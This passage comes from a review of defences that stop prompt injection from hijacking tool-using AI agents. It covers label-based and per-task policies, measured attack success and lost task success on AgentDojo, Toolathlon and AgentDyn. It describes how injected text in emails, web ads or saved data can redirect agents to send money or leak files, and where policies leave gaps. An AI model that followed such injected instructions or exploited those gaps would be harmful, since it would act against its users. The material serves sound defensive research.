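With o1, the loss roughly follows the share of data-dependent tasks. A better model can learn to use hidden variables, but it can't pay a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file if the policy forbids payments after reading such a file. Many of the banking tasks failed for this reason, and Costa and colleagues count those failures as the policy working as intended.

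The match isn't exact, partly because some agents passed tasks by luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only the amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. In other tasks the correct outcome is to do nothing, so an agent passes even if it can't read the data.

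With the checks on, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, excluding those that only change the text of an answer or do things the policy allows. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. Hiding data therefore stops most of these attacks by itself, but the model can still open a variable that contains an injection.

The labels were also tailored to the benchmark. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. Someone deploying an agent doesn't know where attacks will appear and might have to distrust more fields, which would block more tasks. But some fields might be easier to trust in practice. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address.

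### Labels on a plan written in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines labels with a fixed plan. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request. Before anything runs, software works out the label of every value in the program and rejects the whole plan if any step would break the policy. The agent gets no second try, because feedback from a rejected plan could help it find an unsafe plan that passes.

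With the small model GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. These averages give more weight to settings with more attacks. Counting each task once gives 52.6% (51 of 97 tasks) without checks and 27.8% (27 of 97) with them. Label checks lowered the score by 35 points in travel, 29 in Slack, 25 in workspace and 6 in banking.

Girrens and Wang traced where the runs stopped. The share that reached execution fell from about 81% without the checks to about 37% with them. The label check stopped about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

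This rule is stricter than the one in the FIDES tests. FIDES lets an agent send an untrusted summary if the decision to send it was trusted, but SPA checks every argument, and a single untrusted value makes the plan fail. SPA also has no exception for yes-or-no answers. If an untrusted value decides which branch runs, every action inside that branch counts as untrusted. The strict rule protects against forged data as well as injected instructions. In the December bill example, SPA would stop a payment to a forged account number, but it would also stop a payment to a genuine one.

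Without the labels, only 4 of the 949 attacks in this benchmark succeeded, all in one banking task, where injected text passed through the quarantined model and led to three unauthorised transfers and a password change. The label checks stopped all four. The attacks mainly use new instructions to redirect the agent, which a fixed plan already resists. Attacks that forge values inside otherwise normal data would test the labels harder.

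The 24-point loss measures only the effect of the label checks. Nobody ran GPT-5.4-nano as an ordinary agent in this experiment, so the additional loss from planning in advance is unknown.

SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later. For example, an agent might read an Acme invoice on Monday and save the details, and on Tuesday the user might ask it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner sees a description of the saved invoice but not its contents, which are still untrusted. Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. The checks lowered utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, about as much as with single requests. Label creep can therefore continue from one conversation to the next through saved results.

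### Checking where each argument came from

A more selective policy can depend on where the important parts of an action came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a web page and send a summary to Bob. A rule based on the agent's context blocks the message because the agent has read the page, but a rule based on the recipient can allow it because the user named Bob.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares label and provenance policies in one system, FORGE. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the policy against this history. The label policy follows FIDES and blocks consequential actions from untrusted contexts. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the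 action's target came from an acceptable source.

All the agents in the table used GPT-4o, and the user's request was repeated after each round of tool results. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs of the benchmark.

| Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Labels | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
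| Provenance | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

The label policy reduced task success by 50.5 points and the provenance policy by 21.2. Both stopped nearly all the attacks. When Palumbo and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if FORGE had fully blocked its harmful calls, the attack success rates fell to 0.3% for labels and 0.2% for provenance.

This comparison puts labels at a greater disadvantage than a test against full FIDES would, because it used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without hidden variables. The agent's 33.2% is therefore best compared with the 42% that Costa and colleagues measured for label checks alone. Full FIDES reached 50% in their tests. The provenance policy still scored higher than that, although the two studies used different prompts.

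Provenance rules take more work to write because somebody has to decide, for each tool, which arguments matter and which sources are acceptable. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their own rules and tested them on a public benchmark whose tasks they could examine. Rules written for unfamiliar tasks might block more legitimate actions or miss more attacks.

FORGE can also enforce a looser label rule, which blocks an email to an outsider only if the agent has read both untrusted and secret data. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, this rule stopped all five attempts to steal a secret document, and the agent completed all five legitimate tasks. Those tasks involved an internal report and an internal recipient, so the rule would not have blocked them, and the test provides little evidence of how the rule affects task success.

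### Recovering after a block

Some of the loss depends on what the agent can do once the software has refused a call. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a system that tells the agent how it could clear the obstacle. Depending on the policy, the agent may be able to:

- complete a missing earlier step, such as a required check
- get approval for that exact call, which it cannot reuse for another
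- pass the data through an approved program, for example one that removes personal details
- do the risky reading in a separate branch

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. Suppose a support agent must read a public web page and then update an internal database. If it reads the page itself, its context becomes untrusted and it loses access to the database. With APPA, a branch reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name, in a format that the main agent fixed beforehand and that allows no free text. The software then discards the branch and its context.

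This extends the idea behind FIDES's yes-or-no answers. An injection can still make the branch return the wrong severity level, so the deployer must decide whether to treat the returned values as trusted.

APPA also predicts how a call will change the labels. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A check based only on what the agent had already read would allow this, because the agent reads the ledger during the call. APPA adds the ledger's label before checking the call, and so blocks it.

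Kravchenko and colleagues tested three 2026 models on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 multi-step office scenarios. With APPA, agents completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attacks succeeded. Without enforcement, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, and 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. APPA therefore lowered the completion rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

The recovery options explain most of this result. When the researchers removed the suggested remedies, utility with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 35%. When they removed branches instead, it fell to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so the extra blocking did not measurably improve security.

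Bench-Corp favours APPA because its designers built it to test recovery, and the scenarios contain the approvals and earlier steps that recovery needs. Repeating each scenario five times also adds less evidence than running new scenarios would. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs, again with no successful attacks.

Two FIDES-style configurations did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36% to 46% of the runs while 26% to 35% of the attacks succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues set up both configurations and note that the policies lacked some rules that Bench-Corp requires, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps. These scores are therefore weak evidence about FIDES itself. They didn't test APPA on AgentDojo, partly because its attacks no longer succeed against current models even without a defence.

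### Asking a person less often

A label check need not end the task if a person can approve the blocked action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that studies such as the FIDES paper compare agents unfairly, because the protected agent gets no human help while the unprotected agent takes actions that many real products would ask a user to approve. They propose counting approvals as well as completed tasks.

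The Prudentia agent adds three things to FIDES. The planning model is given the policy for each tool and the current label of its context, so it can plan around a restriction. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to give a reason and list the calls it will make next. The user can also endorse a piece of data at the agent's request, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

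The table shows AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The last column is the total number of approvals across all tasks the agent completed when it could request approval without limit.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval, % | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| Bare label checks | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 | about 17 |

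With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. With o3-mini, it needed only slightly fewer than FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia's completion rate with o4-mini was 73.2%, slightly below FIDES's 75.7%.

Labels help a company that already requires approval for every payment and message, because the agent can do more on its own. The loss compared with an unprotected agent still matters to someone who would otherwise let the agent act freely. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Endorsement relies more on that judgement, because if a user endorses an email without noticing an injection, later actions based on it can pass the check without the user being asked again.

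Hiding data can help an agent complete more tasks when it is under attack. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent must comment on or upvote posts on websites that contain injections. Prudentia needed no approvals, and its completion rate was higher than the ordinary agent's in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. The injections often diverted the ordinary agent from its task, but they never reached Prudentia's planning model. The tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can, for example, upvote a post without reading it.

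### Label creep across groups of agents

Labels can also spread from one agent to another. If an agent that has read a secret messages a second agent, the second agent's context is labeled secret too, and so is anything it passes on. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* to find out how much the layout of a group of agents matters.

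The simulation uses no language model. Each task is a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls need the results of others. The program divides the calls among the agents and marks some of them as sources of secret data. When one agent needs another's result, the message travels along the shortest path between them. Every agent on that path picks up the label and keeps it for the rest of the task.

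The layout of connections between agents had a modest effect on how far labels spread. In a mesh, every agent can message every other directly, so a label reaches only the agents that need the data. In a star, all messages pass through a central agent, which soon picks up a secret label and spreads it. With five working agents and four secret sources, the share of calls with a secret label was about 5 percentage points higher in the star than in the mesh, and about 3 points higher in a ring than in the mesh. Across nine layouts, labels spread less when more of the possible links existed, with a rank correlation of −0.96.

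Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread of labels, because each agent saw less. Giving all the secret sources to a few agents helped too. But adding agents can quickly increase the number of links to monitor. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. No layout stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

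The simulation's "utility loss" is the number of calls with a secret label divided by the total number of calls, not the share of tasks that fail. An agent with a secret label can still read files, do calculations and write to people who may see the secret. But if 19 calls go through and the policy blocks the last one, which would have sent the finished report, the user gets nothing. The simulation has no policy that blocks calls and doesn't check whether tasks succeed, so its percentages can't be compared with the losses measured for FIDES or SPA.

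## Allowlists and policies written for each task

A policy written for a single task limits an agent according to what the user asked for, whereas information-flow labels limit it according to what it has read. Under such a policy, an agent may send money when it handles a refund but not when it summarises an inbox. These policies can restrict an agent with little loss of task success. In October 2026, Google researchers tested a system called Sapien with four models. It lowered the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by one to five out of 97, and made little difference on the longer tasks of Toolathlon. Neither result includes the loss from removing an agent's general programming tools.

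### One refund under three kinds of policy

Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", an example from Tiffany and colleagues. The agent has to call `list_transactions` to find the sender and the amount, then `send_money`. It also has tools it doesn't need, such as `send_email`.

The coarsest policy is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use for a task and denies all others. For the refund, the allowlist must include `list_transactions` and `send_money`. This stops a hijacked agent from emailing the user's bank records to an attacker, but the agent can still send any amount to any account.

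A finer policy also restricts the arguments of each call. If the user had asked the agent to send Bob $50, a rule could allow only that payment. But this user gave neither a name nor an amount, so a rule written before the agent starts work can't specify them.

A policy on sequences of calls can refer to the results of earlier calls. In simplified form, Sapien's policy for the refund might look like this:

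```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@history` saves the result of the first call. Two short Python functions then compare the proposed recipient and amount with that result. The agent can't pay anyone before reading the transactions, can't pay someone who sent nothing last week, and can't make a second payment. But if two people sent money that week, the request is ambiguous and the policy lets the agent pay either of them.

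### Choosing the tools in advance

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested an allowlist called Tool Filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools it needs for the request, and the software removes the rest. With GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the tasks only involve reading data, while the attacker usually needs a tool that sends or changes something.

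In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. Tool Filter also fails when the agent has to read something before it can choose its tools. In a long conversation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later request brings back the tool the attack needs.

Allowlists only slightly reduce current models' success on short tasks. Tiffany and colleagues had each of four models write an allowlist for each AgentDojo task, and the agents completed at most two fewer of the 97 tasks than they did with no policy.

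### Progent's rules on single calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that restricts arguments as well as tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a number below a limit or an address that matches a pattern. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally gives the agent the reason so the agent can try something else.

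Progent handles the refund by updating its rules as the agent works:

1. A language model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a policy that allows only `list_transactions`.
2. The agent lists the transactions.
3. The model decides whether this call might require a new policy. It doesn't see the result of the call at this stage, so an injection in the result can't influence the decision.
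4. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes an update, such as allowing a payment of $40 to Alice.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the proposed policy with the current one.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The software automatically applies updates that narrow the policy. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Allowing the payment to Alice is an expansion because the first policy allowed no payments. If it had allowed payments to anyone, restricting them to Alice would have been a narrowing. Even if an injection fools the model that proposes the updates, the agent's permissions can't grow without approval.

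Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would not have to approve many. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in most of their tests, to represent a careless user. With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent and 39.9% without it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. When the researchers kept the first policy for the whole task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time, and utility was lower than with updates.

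Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained utility on both benchmarks, with at most a marginal reduction when they switched to other agent models. On AgentDojo, a manually written rule helped by always allowing common tools that only read non-sensitive data, so an automatically written policy couldn't make a task fail by leaving one out.

### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Sapien also has a language model write the policy, but this model normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and then writes the final version. The software shows this policy to the agent, which can plan its calls around it.

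The policy language builds on regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text. Here the patterns consist of tool calls:

| Pattern | Calls it allows |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | `a`, then `b` |
| `a + b` | either `a` or `b` |
| `a*` | `a` any number of times |
| `a \|\| b` | both `a` and `b`, with their steps in any order relative to each other |

The software turns the policy into a state machine that tracks the agent's progress. For the refund, the agent may at first only list transactions. It may then only make a matching payment, and after that it may do nothing more.

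Tracking progress is harder when one call could belong to either of two jobs. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme to accounting and to answer a question from Bob. Both jobs start with an inbox search, and the policy leaves the search terms open. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either job, so the software keeps both possibilities. After a second search, for "Acme", there are still two ways to match searches to jobs. When the agent forwards an email, the software checks both and keeps only the one in which the Acme search belongs to the invoice job. The agent can work in any order, but it can't forward an email from the wrong search.

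Sapien can also leave part of the policy to be filled in later. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves the rest open. Once the page arrives, the policy-writing model treats its contents as part of the user's request. If the tasks are to forward the Acme invoice to accounting and send Alice a summary of some notes, the new part of the policy allows one forwarded email and one message to Alice. CaMeL can't do this because its plans are fixed. However, an attacker who can edit the list can also change Sapien's policy.

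Sapien can have a second language model check that the summary to Alice matches the notes. This check can only make the policy stricter, so the limits on tools, order and recipients still apply if an attacker fools that model.

### Task success with Sapien

Tiffany and colleagues compared an agent with no policy, one with an allowlist and one with Sapien. They used Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each model wrote its own policies. On AgentDojo, each model's loss in task success with Sapien was small enough to be due to chance.

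AgentDojo's tasks are short, so the researchers also used Toolathlon, a benchmark that *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced. It has 108 tasks across 32 real applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 26.8 rounds of tool calls per task. Programs check the final state of the applications to determine whether the agent completed the task. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

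With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate on the full benchmark, a difference of at most four tasks. To save money, the researchers ran the other models on only 20 randomly chosen tasks from it. On those 20, the four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. With Sapien, Opus 5 completed two fewer tasks, Flash completed one fewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number, and Sonnet 5 completed one more.

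Two runs out of 80 is a loss of 2.5 percentage points. Since at least four runs must have changed outcome, the standard error is also at least 2.5 points, and a true loss of 7 points would still fit the data. The estimate is even less certain because the same 20 tasks appear four times.

Most of the failures Sapien caused came from writing the policy without seeing the data. In one task, the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked the right hotel. In another, the user wanted to update a "standing order" for rent that the bank had stored as a single payment, and the language-model check blocked the change. Some policies also left out a reading tool that the agent turned out to need.

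### Why the finer policy sometimes did better

Sapien's agents had higher task success than agents under an allowlist on Toolathlon overall, and with two of the four models on AgentDojo, even though an allowlist places fewer limits on each call.

The main reason is that an allowlist can only grant a tool completely or not at all. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The model writing the allowlist denied `send_email` because the user hadn't asked the agent to send any emails and the tool could leak data. The to-do list turned out to require a reply, so the task failed. Sapien left a gap in its policy and filled it after reading the to-do list, allowing the agent to email the list's author.

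Sapien's policy also gives the agent an outline of the steps to take. With Sonnet 5, the unrestricted agent ran out of turns on one Toolathlon task that the agent with Sapien completed. Across the full benchmark with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien reduced the number of model calls by 19.9% on tasks that both agents completed and by 24.5% on tasks that both failed. The experiment didn't include an unrestricted agent with the same outline, so the reduction may come from the agent reading the policy rather than from the policy being enforced.

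Allowlists had the opposite effect on some long tasks. When the list lacked a tool that the agent treated as necessary, the agent kept trying until it reached a limit of 200 attempts.

### Blocked calls on long and short tasks

Sapien blocked an average of 2.16 calls per task on the full Toolathlon benchmark, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. Sapien shows the agent which argument failed and the code of the check, which helps it resolve the block.

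On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked only 54 calls in 388 runs, but the agent followed just 17 of them with a call the policy allowed. Of the 20 runs with a blocked call, 11 failed. Most of these blocked calls were for the action the task depended on, such as sending an email or changing the amount of a scheduled payment. If the policy wrongly rejects the new payment amount, the agent has no other way to make the change, so it repeats the call or gives up. A longer task presumably has more steps that the agent can do in another way.

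The number of blocked calls is a poor guide to the loss in task success, because a single mistake in the rule for a payment can do more harm than several blocked searches.

### The added time

Sapien takes longer than an allowlist because the model has to write a more complicated policy. The table gives average times in seconds. The Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the AgentDojo ranges cover all four models.

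| | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, writing the policy | – | 28 | 148 |
| Toolathlon, whole task | 548 | 577 | 679 |
| AgentDojo, writing the policy | – | 18–23 | 43–100 |
| AgentDojo, whole task | 12–62 | 30–62 | 66–144 |

On Toolathlon, Sapien added 131 seconds, or 24%, to the average task. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. When a policy had a gap, filling it later took another 74 to 196 seconds. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step, although checks by a language model added a few seconds to some tasks.

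Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests or letting the agent start as soon as the first part of its policy is ready. They did not test either idea.

### What the Toolathlon baseline had already lost

On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues banned the general Python tool for all three agents, including the otherwise unrestricted one. They say the ban affected a handful of tasks that would have used Python for computation. Any task that failed for lack of Python counted equally against every agent, so Sapien's measured loss doesn't include it.

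The limit on terminal commands applied only to Sapien's agent, so the measured difference includes its effect on task success. The result therefore shows that a detailed policy lowers success only a little once an agent has already lost its main tool for general computation, but not that losing the tool itself has little effect. AgentDojo can't show the effect of losing such a tool because it never offers one. In the office experiments by Mak and colleagues, removing the shell lowered scores by more than 20 points on one benchmark.

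### Forbidding combinations of actions

Another kind of policy restricts which actions an agent may combine. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sorts tools into classes, such as reading, writing and sending data outside the organisation, and forbids certain combinations within a session. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents or send external email, but not both. Forbidding longer sequences catches an agent that first copies the data to a file and then passes it on through an internal message.

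Muruaga's system also checks whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start, and requires approval for high-impact actions. When an agent delegates work to another, the second agent never gets wider permissions than the first. The system leaves detailed checks on arguments, such as whether a refund is for the right amount, to other defences.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task. In the strict version, the software refused every action that needed approval. In the other version, a simulated person approved those actions but couldn't override the remaining rules.

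| Setting | No policy | Strict | With approval | Loss, strict | Loss with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Slack | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

Across all 949 task-attack pairings, the loss was 13.9 points in the strict version and 8.6 points with approval. The workspace setting accounts for more than half of the pairings, but counting each of the 97 tasks once gives almost the same averages. Every run contained an injection, so these losses are not directly comparable with Sapien's, which come from runs without attacks.

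Muruaga also fixed software faults and unworkable policies before the final runs. Someone who deploys such a system without test tasks might not find those problems until users complain.

The same study independently tested Progent. With handwritten policies, Progent's agent completed 88.5% of the workspace runs and 59.7% of the banking runs. These rates are slightly higher than those of Muruaga's own system with approval, but 8 and 9 percentage points lower than those of the agent with no policy. This loss is larger than Shi and colleagues' account suggests. However, Progent ran on its own version of AgentDojo, so the comparison with Muruaga's baseline may not be exact. The version of Progent tested also did not yet use a solver to check updates.

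### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write Muruaga's rules separately for each setting by sorting the tools into classes, listing the outcomes to prevent, and working out which combinations of actions would produce them. The workspace setting, with 32 tools, needed 8 classes, 7 forbidden pairs and 8 longer forbidden sequences. Slack, with 11 tools, needed 6 classes, 3 pairs and 2 longer sequences.

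These numbers are small, but each rule matters. The full set of rules stopped every attempt to steal data in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks. When Muruaga left out one forbidden pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

Rules on individual arguments take more work. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that checks each field of an action separately. For example, a coding agent that reads the log of a failed test can take the path of the file to repair from that log, once a program has checked that the path is valid. But the agent can't use the log to fill in the field that records whether someone has approved the change, even if the log contains the word "approved".

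For each tool, the policy's author must decide which fields untrusted text may fill and what checks the text must pass first. Text that the receiving system will act on, such as a shell command or a change to source code, needs special treatment. The author must also find any other way the agent could produce the same effect without passing the checks.

Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 kinds of action. The policies covered 149 fields and came with 141 tests. The audit found 18 problems, half of them high-severity. Some policies treated text that could change a system's behaviour as harmless data, some let a checked value fill more fields than it should, and some accepted approval written in ordinary language. The final versions had no problems serious enough to prevent their use, but Santos-Grueiro warns that policies written by other people would need their own review.

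Strict authorisation can also stop legitimate work. In 400 coding runs with this system, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and 61 runs ended without authorisation for the agent's proposed change. The study doesn't report how many of the 400 tasks an unrestricted agent would have completed.

Sapien replaces this human work with a few minutes of computation for each request, but a language model can make similar mistakes. Some of Sapien's Toolathlon policies limited the agent to changing a particular code repository but not a particular file, which would let a hijacked agent alter other files in that repository.

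## Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds

Most of the small losses in task success were measured on AgentDojo, where an agent can plan nearly every task from the user's request. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test agents on tasks they can't plan this way. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks. Under four systems that restrict its actions, it completed between 0% and 30.0%. Some later systems lose much less, though one does so only with policies learned from the same benchmark.

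### Steps that the request does not reveal

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. When the agent tries to check out, the shop replies that it has emailed a one-time code to verify the account. The agent has to find that email and send the code to the shop. The user didn't mention email, so a policy written from the request alone will probably allow only the shopping tools, and the purchase will fail.

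The policy could let the agent read email during every purchase, in case a shop asks for a code. But a shop might also require a form on another website, or a bank might ask for its own confirmation. To be sure of never blocking a legitimate step, a policy for request *r* has to allow every call that *r* could require in any situation *w*:

allowed(*r*) ⊇ ⋃<sub>*w*</sub> needed(*r*, *w*).

If a policy lets the agent handle a possible obstacle, it has to allow extra calls, and a hijacked agent can misuse those calls even when the obstacle doesn't arise. A designer who provides for every obstacle will allow most of the catalogue.

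Some systems avoid this by changing the policy while the agent works. They then have to decide which outside text may justify a change. The shop's message about the code and a prompt injection are both instructions from a third party.

Li and colleagues counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to replan based on what it finds. Costa and colleagues classed about a fifth of the tasks as data dependent, but that group includes tasks whose branches a planner can foresee.

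### The AgentDyn tasks

All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and usually involve several applications.

| Suite | Tasks | Tools | Average steps | Average applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 20 | 39 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| GitHub | 20 | 34 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Daily life | 20 | 27 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Every task also has at least one helpful instruction in third-party content that the agent must read to finish. For example, when the agent pushes code to GitHub, it may get a conflict message with instructions to pull the latest version first or force an overwrite. In another case, a friend called Alice emails the user to ask for a new light bulb and includes the username and password for her shopping account so that the user can pay with it. The request is legitimate in the benchmark, though many security filters would flag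 it.

The simulated services respond to what the agent does. If it fills in a web form to request an invoice, a new email arrives with the invoice attached. AgentDojo's web pages and inboxes have mostly fixed content, so its tasks can't include this kind of exchange.

Li and colleagues also moved the attacks to more plausible places. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, whereas AgentDyn puts it in the page's advertising space, which an outsider could buy. AgentDyn pairs its tasks with 28 attacker goals to give 560 attack cases.

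### How the four systems failed

The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the 12 tested models completed when there were no attacks.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | Tool Filter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 28.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 1.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
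| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Agents using Tool Filter completed at most 8.3% of the tasks with any of the 12 models, and agents using Progent completed at most 28.3%. Agents using CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model.

Tool Filter chooses its allowlist before the agent starts, so it usually removed tools that looked irrelevant to the request but turned out to be essential. CaMeL's fixed program could not adapt when new steps came up.

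Progent can update its rules during a task, but it assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. With GPT-4o, it completed none of the shopping tasks, which are the longest.

DRIFT, a 2025 system by some of AgentDyn's designers, plans the agent's steps but gives it some freedom to depart from the plan. A language model reads the request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist of expected arguments. If the agent proposes something else, a validator judges whether to allow it. DRIFT also tries to remove any instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request.

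*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces how this goes wrong. In one task, Lily has emailed the user a link to a shared document, and the user asks the agent to summarise it and email her the summary. The request doesn't give her address, so DRIFT's checklist contains a guess, `lily@domain.com`. When the agent tries to use the address in Lily's email, DRIFT refuses because that address doesn't match the guess, and the summary goes to the guessed address instead. In another task, the user asks the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. DRIFT blocks the first step, copying the repository, because it isn't in the plan.

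Stronger models don't always score higher with DRIFT. GPT-5.1 completed only one task with it, while Qwen3-235B completed eight more tasks with DRIFT than without it. Perhaps the plan helped Qwen organise long tasks, as Sapien's policies seem to have helped some agents on Toolathlon, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

AgentDyn combines unpredictable steps with other difficulties. It has more tools and longer tasks than AgentDojo, and it includes helpful instructions that a defense can mistake for malicious ones. The ProtectAI filter, which removes text that looks like an injection and restricts no tools, reduced GPT-4o's score to zero because it could not tell the two kinds of instructions apart. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it can't show how much of each loss comes from unpredictability alone. The explanations for Tool Filter and DRIFT are still convincing, because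 each system visibly blocked steps that its initial plan had left out.

### How much weight the result can bear

With DRIFT, GPT-4o completes 14 fewer of the 60 tasks, a loss of 23 percentage points. This loss is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points even if the two scores came from separate samples. Tool Filter and Progent differ by one task with GPT-4o, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Scores within a suite are also imprecise, since each task changes the score by 5 points.

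Li and colleagues focus on somewhat old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because newer models have probably learned to resist common attacks, which would make it hard to see what a defence adds. Results for GPT-5-mini support this reasoning, since the standard attack succeeded in only 0.4% of cases without any defence. DRIFT lowered that model's task success by 55 points with almost no security benefit, at least against these attacks. The table above and later experiments show that newer models still lose task success under the defences.

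The agents also had an instruction to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. Without it, they often stopped when a service required a login code. The instruction raises the unrestricted agent's score, which increases the measured loss. It also kept users from approving steps the policy didn't cover, such as checking the inbox. Those approvals would have let some of the blocked purchases go through.

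The researchers ran the defences from their official code, without adapting them to the new tasks. This fairly tests how a published defence performs when installed unchanged, but it is a less fair test of the underlying ideas, because several of these systems were developed with access to AgentDojo and none with access to AgentDyn.

### Policies learned from the same benchmark

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much of the lost task success can be recovered through preparation. The agent chooses its own steps, and ActGov checks each call before it runs. Software fills in a fixed list of facts about the call, such as whether it sends data out, whether the user's task permits the tool, and where an argument came from. A language model supplies the few facts that require understanding text. Ordinary code then applies the policy to these facts and allows or refuses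 the call.

The policy comes from an earlier, offline process:

1. A language model drafts rules from the tool descriptions, records of legitimate tasks, and examples of attacks.
2. A solver searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would allow something that a stated security requirement forbids.
3. The researchers run agents under the draft policy, and the model revises the rules that blocked legitimate work or let attacks through.
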